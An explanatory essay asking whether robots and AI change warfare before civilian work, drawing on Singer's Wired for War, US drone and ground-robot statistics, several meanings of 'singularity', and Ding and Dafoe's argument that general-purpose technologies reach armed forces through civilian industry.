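# Do robots and AI change war before civilian work, and is a singularity coming?

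## The two claims and what they mean

Two predictions about this century concern robots and artificial intelligence (AI). The first is that they will transform war before they transform civilian work. The second is that they are leading to a singularity, a break after which technology progresses far faster than before. People often hold both views, and P. W. Singer's *Wired for War* (2009) brought them together for a wide public. Singer studied war at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. According to him, the book became a New York Times bestseller, and the US Army, the US Navy and the Royal Air Force put it on their professional reading lists.

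Singer drew his material from the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. US forces went into Iraq with a handful of drones (uncrewed aircraft) and no ground robots (uncrewed land vehicles), and by early 2009 they had thousands of each. Pilots in Nevada fired missiles at people in Iraq, then drove home for dinner. Bomb-disposal teams sent robots towards roadside bombs instead of soldiers. Singer concluded that humans were losing their 5,000-year monopoly on fighting wars.

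The fourth chapter of *Wired for War*, on exponential trends, connects robots at war to the singularity. It starts with Moore's law, the observation that the computing power of a chip doubles roughly every two years. In an excerpt, Singer (2009) writes that one transistor cost about five dollars in 1965 and that by 2005 the same money bought five million. Cheaper chips make robots cheaper and smarter, and a law-journal review of the book followed this argument to its conclusion, machines that think and feel in the fairly near future.

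Both predictions therefore rest on the same exponential trend, and it is easy to overstate what that trend implies. In a talk that February, Singer said that chips doubling every two years would make robots a billion times more powerful within 25 years. Doubling at that pace for 25 years gives a factor of about 6,000, and reaching a billion would require a doubling every ten months. An exponential trend is also not a break in itself, since each doubling takes as long as the one before.

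Other writers made the same connection more bluntly. Danaylov (2009), in *Dawn of the Kill-Bots*, ended a series of posts about armed robots in Iraq and Afghanistan with an instalment on the singularity. Zweibelson (2023), in a US Marine Corps University journal, still discussed the future of warfare and a "singularity event" together.

### Robots, remote control and autonomy

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts physically on them, whether or not a person steers it. Factory arms, self-driving taxis and drones all qualify. A chatbot is AI but not a robot, because it has no body. A bomb-disposal machine that a soldier steers remotely is a robot with very little AI. The prediction about war therefore covers two technologies, and it could be right about one and wrong about the other.

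Remote control means that a person steers the machine from a distance and makes its decisions. Autonomy means that the machine carries out a stated function, such as navigation, without a person steering it. A single machine can be autonomous in one function and wholly dependent on a person in another, so the function always needs to be named. *The Robotics Revolution*, Singer's 2012 essay for Brookings, describes the MQ-9 Reaper, an armed American drone that could take off, land and follow a planned route on its own but did not decide whom to attack.

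The boundary between remote control and autonomy is less clear in practice than in the definitions. Singer said in an interview with Harper's, *Prepare for the Robot Wars* (2009), that on many of the most sophisticated systems the human role had already shrunk to a veto, which people were afraid to use against the computer's judgement. A person is formally in charge of such a weapon, but in how it chooses targets it may be closer to autonomous than to remote-controlled.

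### Four senses of "first"

"War comes first" sounds like one claim. It contains at least four, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

1. Armed forces pay for the invention first. The evidence is in research budgets and contracts.
2. Armed forces use it first. Here the dates of first service matter, and a single working machine is enough.
3. Armed forces use it at scale first. This is a claim about diffusion, the spread of a technology from its first users to most of those who could use it.
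4. It replaces or changes people's work in the armed forces first. Counting machines will not settle this one. The evidence has to come from what soldiers and civilian workers do all day, and how many of them are still doing it.

The computer shows how much the four can differ. The US Army paid for ENIAC, an electronic computer completed in 1945, because it wanted faster artillery firing tables. The armed forces have a strong case on money and a respectable one on early use. Their money continued to matter for decades. The Brookings essay describes the military as the main spender on computer research around 1980, and a key customer, in a comparison that Singer credits to Bill Gates.

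Civilians came to use more computers than any army could have. As computers shrank, people found more uses for them, and they spread through offices, farms and kitchens. Singer counted more than a hundred in one family car.

The fourth sense is hard to test fairly. Before ENIAC, people worked out firing tables with desk calculators, so one of the first tasks computers took over was military. But most of the work that computers went on to change was clerical, in banks, insurance companies and ordinary offices. Anyone who counts single tasks can find an early example for either side, so whole occupations or whole kinds of military unit make a fairer test.

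Part of the difficulty is that the computer is a general-purpose technology. Like electricity, it keeps improving, has uses almost everywhere and makes other inventions more valuable. Such a technology has many first users, one for each application. Robots and AI may well be general-purpose technologies too.

Two more terms describe how technology moves between military and civilian use. A spin-off is a military technology that civilians later adopt. Drone surveillance, for example, spread from armies to border guards, then to police forces and environmental monitoring. A spin-on (some authors say spin-in) is a civilian technology that the military later adopts. Consumers bought so many digital cameras that the cost of giving robots vision fell by as much as 75 percent, according to Singer. Civilians began air freight in 1919, and air forces later took it up on a huge scale.

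A single machine can be both military and civilian. A military robot may use a camera that consumer demand made cheaper, and a logging company may later buy the robot. The question of which sector the robot came from then has no single answer, so it is better to ask about the camera, the airframe and the software separately.

### Five meanings of "singularity"

The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a function breaks down, usually because its value grows towards infinity. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, similarly says a model has a singularity if the quantity it tracks grows without limit as some finite date approaches. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. The model stops fitting the world at some earlier point, and the interesting question is how large the quantity has become by then.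 Outside mathematics the word has at least five meanings.

The first is the intelligence explosion. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine by the end of the twentieth century. He also thought it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

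Good's argument depends on repeated improvement. In an intelligence explosion, AI improves AI, and each round of improvement makes the next larger or faster. AI that helps build its successor does not meet that definition if the gains shrink from round to round, and Ord explicitly allows that the process could fizzle out this way.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave "singularity" its second meaning, a horizon beyond which prediction fails. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge described it as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Vinge had noticed the problem in fiction, where writers who tried to extrapolate carefully kept reaching a future they could not describe. The cause would be greater-than-human intelligence, which Vinge thought could arise in four ways: computers that become that intelligent, large networks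 that do so together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. Vinge expected the singularity between 2005 and 2030.

The physicist Stanislaw Ulam had already recalled John von Neumann talking in the 1950s about an approaching "essential singularity" in human history. Vinge thought von Neumann meant ordinary progress, only faster. Vinge's own version requires superhuman intelligence, without which he thought the world would get only a glut of technical riches.

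Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, describes the singularity as a merger of people and AI. His version was well known when *Wired for War* appeared, and it is probably still the most famous. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), Kurzweil expects AI to do everything a human being can do by 2029, and people to multiply their intelligence a billionfold by 2045 by merging with it. He bases these dates on a "law of accelerating returns", an exponential trend in technology as a whole. Good expects machines to leave human intelligence far behind, whereas Kurzweil expects people to advance with the machines, into a world that, in a passage Danaylov quotes, is "still human but transcends our biological roots". If links between brain and computer never work well, Kurzweil is wrong about the singularity, but Good may still be right.

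The fourth meaning is economic. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, defines it as a boundary in the progress of information technology and AI after which economic growth rises sharply. Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, does not accept that very cheap computing would be enough, because production also takes labour, energy and raw materials, and people also consume physical goods such as food. Growth may climb without limit if information can replace those other inputs. Otherwise, even very large improvements in computing eventually add little to the economy as a whole. Nordhaus tested this on US data and judged that the economic singularity was not near. An intelligence explosion could in principle take place inside a few data centres while a bottleneck, a step that nobody can speed up, kept the wider economy growing at its usual rate.

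Finally, people use "singularity" loosely for any turning point. In an interview with The Network Portrait, Singer said of drone crews who fight all day and then go home: "a singularity, so to speak, and we're already there". Carl Shulman and Stuart Armstrong use the word for the intelligence explosion, but note that others apply it to accelerating change in general. The loose sense is harmless in conversation, but it can mislead in an argument because turning points are easy to find and a reader may take one as evidence for Good's explosion or Kurzweil's merger.

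### Why neither claim implies the other

If "singularity" is used loosely enough to include remote warfare, then showing that drones have changed war also shows that a singularity has arrived. Under any of the four stricter meanings, the two predictions can be true or false in all four combinations. The scenarios below use the fourth sense of "first", which concerns people's work, and Good's meaning of "singularity".

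If both claims are true, armies will hand scouting, supply and much of the shooting to machines through the 2030s, and whole categories of soldier will disappear. Meanwhile, warehouses, hospitals and offices will employ about as many people as before, in much the same jobs. AI systems will then take over AI research, and each new generation will arrive sooner and be a bigger improvement than the one before.

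*War first, no singularity.* The front line empties of people in the same way. Civilian firms follow over the next thirty years, as they learn to make the machines safe and cheap. AI keeps improving, but each improvement takes more effort than the last, and historians come to group robots with earlier military inventions such as the tank and the aeroplane.

If civilian work changes first and a singularity follows, software firms automate their own programmers, then their own researchers, while defence ministries are still writing requirements for vehicles due in eight years. The intelligence explosion starts in a commercial data centre. None of Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence involves war, and one of the early symptoms he predicted, automation taking over higher and higher levels of work, is civilian.

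If both claims are false, robotaxis and office software change civilian jobs over several decades, and armies buy adapted versions later. Progress is useful but uneven, and it never accelerates out of control. Vinge described something like this limited progress as the way the singularity might fail to happen. In his version, hardware would level off because nobody could automate its design, and the result would look like a golden age as well as an end of progress.

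Changing the sense of "first" changes the details, but either claim could still be true or false regardless of the other. The two claims therefore need different evidence. Drone counts at the front help show whether war is changing before civilian work, and measurements of the pace of AI research help show whether AI can improve AI, but each provides almost no evidence on the other question.

The two claims are logically independent, but war could still affect whether a singularity happens. Vinge argued that the military, economic and even artistic advantages of automation are so attractive that a country that banned it would only ensure that somebody else got it first. On that view, war helps bring about the singularity. Danaylov noted that a large enough war could instead destroy the capacity for further progress, which would delay the singularity or prevent it.

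## The case that robots change war first

Singer's argument does not depend on armed forces liking new machines, and *Wired for War* includes a long history of them turning robots down. Nikola Tesla offered the US government a radio-controlled boat in the 1890s, and an official in Washington laughed at the idea. In 1979 the US Army began work on a small reconnaissance drone, the Aquila, and planned to buy 780 for $560 million. The Army kept adding requirements, which made the aircraft heavier and easier to shoot down. By 1987 it had spent over $1 billion and had only a few prototypes.

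Technology helped end this resistance. By 1995 engineers had connected drones to GPS, the satellite navigation system, so a drone could always determine its location. But large orders did not come for another six years, and Singer attributes most of the change to demand.

### Demand after 2001

In February 2000 John Warner, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, wrote two targets into the defence budget. A third of the aircraft meant to attack deep behind enemy lines were to fly without crews by 2010, and a third of ground combat vehicles were to have no driver by 2015. Warner was mainly concerned about casualties. The US had just fought over Kosovo without losing anyone in combat, and he believed the public would never again accept losses on the scale of Korea or Vietnam.

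The targets had little effect by themselves. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2012), a briefing for Congress, gives a 2010 inventory that includes only two drones designed from the start as combat aircraft, both of them Navy demonstrators.

War sped up the arming of drones. In 2000 and 2001 the CIA's unarmed Predator surveillance drones spotted Osama bin Laden in Afghanistan several times, but the CIA and the US Air Force could not agree on who should pay the $2 million needed to add missiles. After the attacks of September 11 the cost was no longer an obstacle, and according to Singer armed Predators hit about 115 targets in Afghanistan in their first year.

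Demand for ground robots came from roadside bombs. Insurgents in Iraq carried out 5,607 roadside-bomb attacks in the first year of fighting, and by 2006 they were averaging nearly 2,500 a month. A bomb-disposal team could expect more than 600 calls in one tour. The PackBot, a tracked robot about the size of a lawnmower, let teams inspect and dismantle bombs from a safe distance. By October 2006, ground robots had dealt with over 11,000 roadside-bomb incidents, according to the Pentagon's *Unmanned Systems Roadmap 2007-2032*. Attitudes also changed quickly. "Three years ago, I had to beg people to try a robot," one interviewee recalled in The Vindicator's May 2006 article *In Afghanistan, Iraq, robots save American lives*.

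The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2011-2036* later gave the same explanation as Singer, that the demands of combat at the time had largely sparked the rapid growth.

### How many robots the US had

The US went into Afghanistan with a handful of drones and no ground robots. In 2012, Singer's Brookings essay put the American force at more than 8,000 drones and more than 12,000 ground robots. The table gives the figures in between.

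| Date | Ground robots | Drones |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | – | 167 |
| Invasion of Iraq, 2003 | 0 | – |
| End of 2004 | 150 | – |
| End of 2005 | 2,400 | – |
| End of 2006 | about 5,000 | – |
| 2008 | about 12,000 | 5,331 |
| May 2009 | over 12,000 | over 7,000 |
| 2010 | – | 7,454 |
| 2012 | over 12,000 | over 8,000 |

The drone totals for 2002 and 2010 come from the Congressional Research Service, and the rest come from Singer. The growth is real, but several of the figures should be read with caution.

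"From a handful to 8,000" compares the number of drones over one battlefield with the total the US owned. The US inventory still grew more than fortyfold in eight years, from 167 to 8,000.

The ground-robot figure is less reliable. In Singer's book, 12,000 is a projection for the end of 2008. Brookings' *Military Robots and the Laws of War* gives it as the number of robots operating in Iraq, and by 2012 it is used for the whole American force. If all three are right, the force stopped growing after 2008. Franklin Rosenblatt, a US Army lawyer who reviewed the book, took from it that robots were doubling in number every nine months. At that rate, 12,000 robots at the end of 2008 would have become 192,000 by the end of 2011. Wartime demand produced a steep rise and then a plateau, as one would expect once most of the units that needed a robot had one.

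Most of the drones were also very small. Of the 7,454 in the 2010 inventory, 5,346 were Ravens, four-pound aircraft that a soldier throws into the air to see over the next hill. The US had only 161 Predators and 54 of the larger Reapers. By early 2014 the Ravens alone numbered 7,332, according to AIN's *Pentagon Issues 25-Year Unmanned Systems Roadmap* (2014). The number of drones is therefore a poor measure of how much of the fighting they did.

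Drone flying hours are a better measure, and they also rose steeply, from about 165,000 a year in 2006 to more than 550,000 by about 2010, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Defense official hails effect of unmanned aircraft on warfare*. But crewed aircraft still took 92 percent of what the Pentagon spent on buying aircraft, as the security-law site Lawfare noted when the congressional briefing came out. The US had 10,767 crewed aircraft.

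The Brookings essay's most telling evidence that robots changed people's work is that in 2011 the Air Force trained more drone operators than fighter and bomber pilots combined. In bomb disposal, the person who used to walk up to the bomb now drove a machine up to it. Both jobs still needed people, and the technology was mostly remote control. The PackBot came with so much AI software that the Army asked its maker, iRobot, to remove some of it. So although these wars are good evidence that robots reached the front early, they are weak evidence that AI did.

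### Police, farms and freight

Singer then argues that once the armed forces have proved a use for robots, civilians copy it. In *The Robot Wars Have Arrived*, an interview about the book, Singer (2009) called the military "a primary buyer right now" and expected a massive expansion in each area where robots proved useful.

Some military robot technology had already moved into civilian use. The US Department of Homeland Security flew a Predator along the Mexican border through most of 2005 and 2006, and it helped in 2,309 arrests. The Roomba vacuum cleaner grew out of Fetch, a robot that iRobot designed in 1997 to clear unexploded bomblets from Air Force runways. In the Brookings essay, Singer expected police to use drones next. A firm that made small surveillance drones in the US had in effect one customer, the military. If the government opened civilian airspace, the firm could also sell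 to as many as 21,000 state and local police agencies. Freight companies were looking at cargo drones, and Singer expected robots to watch fields, spray crops and eventually pick them.

The farming example does not fit the sequence very well. According to the book, more than 4,500 drones were spraying crops in Japan, not many fewer than the 5,331 drones the whole US military owned in 2008. The American drones were mostly flying cameras, so Japanese farmers were probably not copying the US Army.

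Singer also limits the claim. When inventors start looking for profit in a technology, he writes, "the civilian side then starts to lead the way for the military". His example is air freight, which civilians began. His full claim is therefore that armed forces go first, prove that the machines work, and then fall behind. That is more plausible than a permanent military lead, and it is roughly what happened with small camera drones. It is also harder to test, because Singer doesn't say when civilians take the lead. If civilians are ahead in some year, a supporter can always reply that the military phase has just ended.

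### The car, the computer and the atomic bomb

While researching the book, Singer asked people what moment in history robotics most resembled. Engineers tended to pick the early car, Bill Gates picked the computer around 1980, and scientists often mentioned the atomic bomb.

The car is the weakest of these examples for the claim about war. According to the Brookings essay, Ford went from fewer than 1,000 cars a year to a million within a decade, "especially spurred on" by the First World War. The book has a similar comparison, from a report by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, which starts with 239 Model Ts in 1908. But the Model T only went on sale that October. The war may have helped, but Ford was already selling hundreds of thousands of cars a year to civilians by the time the US entered it in 1917.

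The computer is a better comparison, though mainly for funding. Singer thought robotics in 2012 depended on military money much as computing had around 1980. But in the passage Singer quotes, Gates imagines robots becoming "a nearly ubiquitous part of our day-to-day lives" and doesn't mention armies. The comparison can therefore support Singer's view of who pays for a young technology while suggesting that the technology changes civilians' lives most.

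The military came first with the atomic bomb, in money, use and scale. But the bomb is the parallel least like robots, as Singer explains. Only a great power could build a bomb, while Singer said in a 2009 talk that anyone could build something much like a Raven drone at home for about $1,000. The scientists who brought up the bomb were making a different point. They saw talented young engineers moving towards exciting, well-funded work and worried that they would later regret it.

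None of the three shows that robots had to reach war first. The argument still needs a reason why armed forces would buy a machine that civilians would not yet use.

### Why armed forces buy early

Danger is the main reason, because a robot that does a job slowly and badly is still worth having if the job kills people. A navy petty officer whose team had lost a PackBot to a roadside bomb wrote to its maker that "when a robot dies, you don't have to write a letter to its mother". Reaching casualties under fire is another dangerous job. A former Special Forces officer told Singer that sending a medic to do it can end with two dead instead of one.

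Military robot makers also benefit from having one rich customer. A young firm can win a bulk order by persuading the Pentagon, while selling to households means persuading thousands of people to try an unproven product. In 2008, iRobot won a military contract worth $286 million for up to 3,000 machines. During the wars, the Pentagon also skipped most of its own procedures. The Congressional Research Service describes demand for drones in the field as "essentially unconstrained", and money for urgent needs let commanders take new models straight to the front without the usual competitive trials.

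Armed forces tolerate failures that would take a civilian product off the market. At one point Foster-Miller, which made the PackBot's main rival, the Talon, was building 50 to 60 robots a month and repairing another hundred. One Talon survived three explosions and got new arms and cameras each time. Some soldiers strapped mines to the MARCBOT, a $5,000 scouting robot, and blew it up along with the insurgent it had found. Planners accepted such losses in future wars too. In a fictional scenario in the Department of Defense roadmap, commanders let a cheap underwater drone run out of power while it follows a submarine, because they value the mission more than the drone.

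Even dangerous faults did not always end a programme. Singer reports that an automatic gun that shot down incoming mortar rounds over American bases once locked on to an American helicopter. Its operators had it reconfigured and kept using it. A civilian regulator would very likely have grounded a delivery drone for a less serious fault.

Civilian rules are another obstacle that war mostly removes. A drone crew needed no licence from the US aviation authority to fly over Iraq, but at home even the border agency had to apply for a certificate before flying drones along the Texas border. It got one in June 2010, while other requests reportedly waited because of safety concerns, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Homeland Security* (2010). In 2012 Congress was still debating how to keep drones safely apart from other aircraft (Elias, *Pilotless Drones*, 2012). An army in a war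 zone also usually avoids the lawsuit that a company can expect if its robot injures a passer-by.

Enemies also exploit weaknesses in military robots. Insurgents in Iraq used a $29 program, written for downloading films illegally, to watch the video from American drones. They also captured a ground robot and sent it back carrying a bomb. Weaknesses like these soon led to deaths, so armed forces had to fix them quickly. When bomb-disposal crews needed to steer robots from inside armoured vehicles, engineers designed an antenna mount and began delivering it in under 12 months, according to the Robotic Systems Joint Project Office's *Unmanned Ground Systems Roadmap* (2011).

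Most of these pressures exist only in wartime. The Army spent eight years on the Aquila in peacetime, but later took less than a year over an antenna mount during a war. The roadmap that AIN reported on in 2014 forecast that drone spending would grow until 2015 and then decline. These pressures therefore explain why armed forces that are fighting and losing people adopt robots early, but they do much less to explain why a peacetime army would be ahead of a delivery company.

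### A worked example

A calculation with invented figures shows how much danger matters. Suppose a delivery robot costs $100,000 and is still so unreliable that its owner loses it on one trip in 50. Suppose also that an army and a city both value preventing a death at $10 million. The army wants to use the robot for supply runs under fire, and a company wants to use it to deliver parcels. The example ignores the cargo and the driver's truck.

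| Cost per trip (invented figures) | Supply run under fire | City delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a driver dies | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 20 million |
| Expected cost of that death | $5,000 | $0.50 |
| Wages and running costs with a driver | $30 | $30 |
| **Total with a driver** | **$5,030** | **$30.50** |
| Expected loss of the robot | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Running costs of the robot | $10 | $10 |
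| **Total with the robot** | **$2,010** | **$2,010** |

The robot saves the army about $3,000 a trip. In the city it costs 66 times as much as a driver.

The break-even point is the loss rate at which the robot and the driver cost the same. Under fire, the army can afford to spend $5,020 a trip on lost robots (the driver's $5,030 minus the robot's $10 running cost), which is one robot every 20 trips. The delivery company can afford only $20.50 a trip, or one robot about every 4,900 trips. The robot is now lost on one trip in 50, so it has to become about 98 times more reliable before the company should want it.

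That comparison favors the robot because it leaves out any harm to people from failures in the city. If one failure in a hundred kills a passer-by, each failure costs another $100,000 on average, and the company then needs nearly 9,800 trips between failures.

The break-even loss rate also depends on price. A Predator cost just under $4.5 million. At that price, with everything else unchanged, the army would break even only if it lost no more than one machine in about 900 trips. Real drones crashed more often than crewed aircraft and carried expensive sensors. The Congressional Budget Office, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, warned that high losses could cancel out the savings.

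The result also depends on how dangerous the job is, and hardly at all on whether it is military. If the driver worked on a quiet base far from the fighting, the army's numbers would look like the delivery company's. The example therefore supports a narrower claim than "war first". Robots should arrive early in the most dangerous military jobs, such as bomb disposal and scouting, but no earlier in military kitchens, depots and offices than in civilian ones. They should also arrive fairly early in sufficiently dangerous civilian jobs, such as handling radioactive waste.

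### Checking the Moore's law passage

The Brookings essay repeats the billionfold claim from Singer's 2009 talk, with the same arithmetic error. Doubling every two years for 25 years gives 12.5 doublings, or a factor of about 5,800. A billionfold increase would take almost 30 doublings.

Singer's own transistor prices do not support the claim either. They imply a doubling about every 21 or 22 months, or a factor of around 15,000 over 25 years.

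The essay then offers a cautious alternative. If technology moves "at a pace just 1/1000th slower" than in the past, Singer writes, robots would be only a million times more powerful. But slowing the pace by a thousandth would only reduce the increase from a billion times to roughly 980 million. For the increase to be a million times, the pace would have to fall by a third, to one doubling every 15 months. Singer seems to have divided the final result by a thousand instead of slowing the growth.

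The case for war going first still holds, because it doesn't depend on the billion figure. Danger, a single buyer and urgent funding made robots worth buying in 2005, even with the chips available then. The Talon could see in the dark because its makers put a soldier's night-vision goggles over the camera, and it ran on snowmobile treads. Foster-Miller turned it into an armed robot in six months for less than $3 million.

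Even the correct version of Moore's law would do little to put armed forces ahead, since cheaper chips reach a toy company and an army at about the same time. A chip that is 5,800 times faster also doesn't make a robot 5,800 times better at climbing stairs or recognising a civilian. The bad arithmetic weakens Singer's forecasts of how capable robots would become, and so the link between war robots and a singularity, more than it weakens the claim that robots change war first. Singer was careful about that link in *Gaming the Robot Revolution* (2009), where he wrote that an explosion of AI beyond human intelligence was "by no means certain" and pointed out that his Roomba still got stuck under the sofa.

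### From *Wired for War* to *Burn-In*

Eleven years after *Wired for War*, Singer was paying much more attention to civilian work. In 2020 he and August Cole published *Burn-In*, a thriller about cyberterrorism based on research into AI and robots. ASU News' *AI may present a different kind of revolution* reports a talk he gave that May, in which he said AI had already disrupted "everything from finance to medicine". He cited studies with estimates that automation will replace between 9 and 47 percent of current occupations within two decades, and thought even the lowest figure would be a very big deal for the economy and society.

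The studies' estimates differ by a factor of five, so the range is not much use as a forecast, but it does show what had come to worry him. In 2009 he thought the great change was that people were losing their monopoly on fighting wars. By 2020 he was describing a new industrial revolution with winners and losers at every level of the economy.

In 2020, Singer pointed to another civilian cause, arguing that the coronavirus pandemic had drastically accelerated automation. Robots were delivering groceries and cleaning hospitals and subways, and telemedicine had advanced as far in a couple of weeks as the industry had expected it to in ten years. This fits his older argument because an infectious disease makes ordinary work dangerous. For a while, a hospital cleaner had some of the same reasons to want a robot as a bomb-disposal team in Iraq.

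## The case that armed forces follow civilian industry

Danger can explain why an army wants robots before a delivery company does, but the army still needs motors, software and mechanics to run them in every unit. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) argues that with the broadest technologies these come from the civilian economy, so armed forces change late and those with a strong civilian industry behind them gain most. Jeffrey Ding is a political scientist, and Allan Dafoe was then director of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. They tested the argument on electricity and published a revised version in a security journal in 2023.

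### What makes a technology general-purpose

Ding and Dafoe adopt the economists' three marks of a general-purpose technology: continual improvement, wide use and strong links with other inventions. Wide use means many different uses as well as many users. A screw fails this test because almost every industry uses screws, but only to fasten things together. Strong links mean that most of the benefit depends on changes in other technologies. A factory owner who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor and changed nothing else saved little energy. The large gains came when every machine had its own motor, which let owners remove the shafts and belts running from the central engine and rearrange the factory.

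On this account, an armed force resembles a small economy, with branches and units in place of industries, so a general-purpose technology should affect many parts of it. Computers help with targeting, supply, code-breaking and budgets, while nuclear fission had essentially one military application, the bomb. This breadth also makes the effects hard to foresee. For most of the eighteenth century, for example, the steam engine was used only to pump water out of mines.

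Some of the effect should be indirect. A country with more productive factories can build more and better weapons, even if its soldiers never use the new technology. Ding and Dafoe cite Michael Beckley's study of hundreds of battles and wars between 1898 and 1987, which found that countries with more productive economies also fought more effectively.

The effects should also come late, because people have to invent the complementary machines, learn new skills and reorganise their work. Economists saw this delay with computers. Robert Solow complained in 1987 that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Ding and Dafoe expect armed forces to go through the same process.

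Finally, Ding and Dafoe consider who benefits. Civilians have far more uses for such a technology than soldiers do, so most of its engineers, suppliers and technical standards are civilian. Other political scientists, including Daniel Drezner and Michael Horowitz, had suggested that this would narrow the gap between strong and weak armed forces, since private firms would sell the technology widely. Ding and Dafoe reply that buying the equipment is not enough, just as buying one dynamo does not electrify a military.

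### How electricity reached armed forces

The main inventions came within about two decades of each other. Ding and Dafoe date the dynamo, which turns motion into electric current, to 1871 and the steam turbine generator to 1884. The 2023 version dates the dynamo to 1866 and adds the transformer of 1886.

Many people expected terrible new weapons. A publication in 1889 described engines that would give the enemy electric shocks, and another in 1896 predicted rays of destruction. Experts also misjudged less dramatic uses. Bradley Fiske, a US naval officer with more than 130 inventions who spent much of his career promoting electricity in the fleet, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever".

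Electricity came into military use through lamps, telephones and gun controls. The French used searchlights when the Prussians besieged Paris in 1870. New York's harbour forts got dynamos for searchlights in 1898, and in 1905 the US government bought 1,300 telephone sets for military use. On battleships, electrical instruments let one officer fire all the heavy guns together at long range. For each of two applications, the table gives Ding and Dafoe's dates for one service that adopted it early and one that adopted it late.

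| Application | Enabling invention | First military use | First use in war | Wide use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio at sea | 1888 | 1900 | 1904–05 | 1914 |
| Radio in aircraft | 1888 | 1916–18 | First World War | 1938 |
| Electric firing of naval guns | 1886 | early 1870s | 1914–18 | 1914 |
| Electric firing of army guns | 1886 | 1950s | 1960s | 1960s |

Some of these dates are odd. The British navy had electric firing more than a decade before the motor that Ding and Dafoe list as the enabling invention. The army row follows a single type of gun, the minigun, so it is a poor guide to when armies as a whole electrified. But other evidence points to a long delay. Radar arrived only around the Second World War, and Britain didn't set up an army corps to maintain electrical and mechanical equipment until 1942. By May 1945 that corps had 158,000 officers and men.

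Civilian factories were also slow to adopt electricity. Electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the horsepower in US manufacturing in 1899 and 55 percent in 1919. By 1914, about half of the British battle fleet had central electric firing. The comparison is rough, but the best navy seems to have been about as far along as American factories. Electrification is therefore good evidence that military transformation takes decades, but weak evidence that it takes longer than civilian transformation.

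There is better evidence that armed forces depended on civilians. Before 1898, every electrical project in the US military used direct current, while civilian utilities were changing to alternating current. Separate power systems for the forts became expensive, so the Army adopted the civilian standard. It also struggled to keep its electricians. According to Ding and Dafoe, an electrician-sergeant earned about $40 a month before the First World War, while a civilian with similar skills earned about $100. They also examined the files of more than 8,000 men who appealed against conscription in Middlesex, England, between 1916 and 1918. Among the men who argued that their civilian work mattered more to the country, electrical workers far outnumbered workers in chemicals, steel or submarines.

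Electricity's indirect effect on war was probably larger than any single military use of it. Britain had 154 aeroplanes in August 1914, and four years later its factories were building 30,000 a year. Ding and Dafoe attribute this growth to cheap electricity and the mass production it made possible.

### Russia's telephones and submarines

Russia was an early military user of electricity. Its electric mines damaged two British ships in the Crimean War of the 1850s, and in 1877 Japan sent a delegation to learn from the Russian Mine School. In 1904, during the Russo-Japanese War, Russian forces jammed the radios of Japanese battleships, the first use of electronic warfare. The Russian military also trained scientists, subsidised domestic electrical firms and tested their products.

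Ten years after the jamming, the Germans captured about 100,000 Russian soldiers at the Battle of Tannenberg. One of Russia's two main armies there had 25 telephones and a handful of Morse machines. It also lacked the equipment and skills to encrypt its messages, so the Germans could read its marching orders. Russia had no leading electrical company of its own and imported its high-voltage transformers and measuring instruments. The war cut off those imports, and Russian factories could not replace them. Russia's electricity production per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930.

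Ding and Dafoe use submarines to test whether Russia fell behind Britain only because it was poorer or its officers were more hostile to new technology. Submarines appeared at about the same time but had few uses. If poverty or conservatism were the whole explanation, Russia should have failed with submarines too, but it had 18 when war broke out, and its best classes matched foreign ones. In the Baltic, British submarines sank 15 merchant ships and one class of Russian submarine sank eight. In the Black Sea, Russian submarines sank or captured 25 ships.

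The comparison is imperfect because submarines ran on batteries under water, which made them partly an application of electricity, and Russia depended on Germany for some of their engines. Ding and Dafoe also accept that a single case can't prove a general theory. The contrast still makes sense, because Russia could find enough skilled people for 18 submarines but not for telephones and codes throughout an army of millions.

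Ding's later book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), applies the same idea to whole economies. A journal roundtable, *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), discusses two of its examples. Germany had the star chemists of the late nineteenth century, but the US spread basic chemical processes through more industries. Japan led in consumer electronics in the 1980s, but computers spread further through the American economy. Ding gives much of the credit to schools and universities that train large numbers of ordinary engineers. The book supports the military argument only indirectly, since it is about economic power. Ding says in ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers* that he concentrates on economic power because it is the easiest kind of power to turn into other kinds.

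### Are aircraft and robots general-purpose?

Ding and Dafoe leave aircraft out of the theory because an aircraft engine has few uses, although aircraft kept improving and benefited from other inventions. There is no word like "electrification" or "computerisation" for aircraft engines.

The economist Vernon Ruttan disagreed. *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?* (Ruttan 2006) counts aircraft among six general-purpose technologies, alongside nuclear power, computers, semiconductors, the internet and space technology. Ruttan is less interested in how many uses a technology has than in how far it affected products and productivity across American industry. He argues that in all six cases, military orders helped producers gain experience quickly, which made the technology better and cheaper. Boeing doubted that airlines would buy enough of its first jet airliner, the 707, to cover its development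 cost. An Air Force contract for a tanker aircraft solved the problem.

If aircraft count as a general-purpose technology, the theory has to account for one that armed forces pushed forward from the start. The US Army ordered its first plane from the Wright brothers in 1908, and Ruttan thinks airlines would have switched to jets much more slowly without the Second World War and the Korean War. Ding and Dafoe's definition does not depend on who adopts a technology first, so they are not excluding aircraft just because the case is inconvenient for the theory. But they admit that the boundary is fuzzy. In the roundtable, Drezner adds that nobody can reliably identify a general-purpose technology in advance, which limits the theory's use for prediction.

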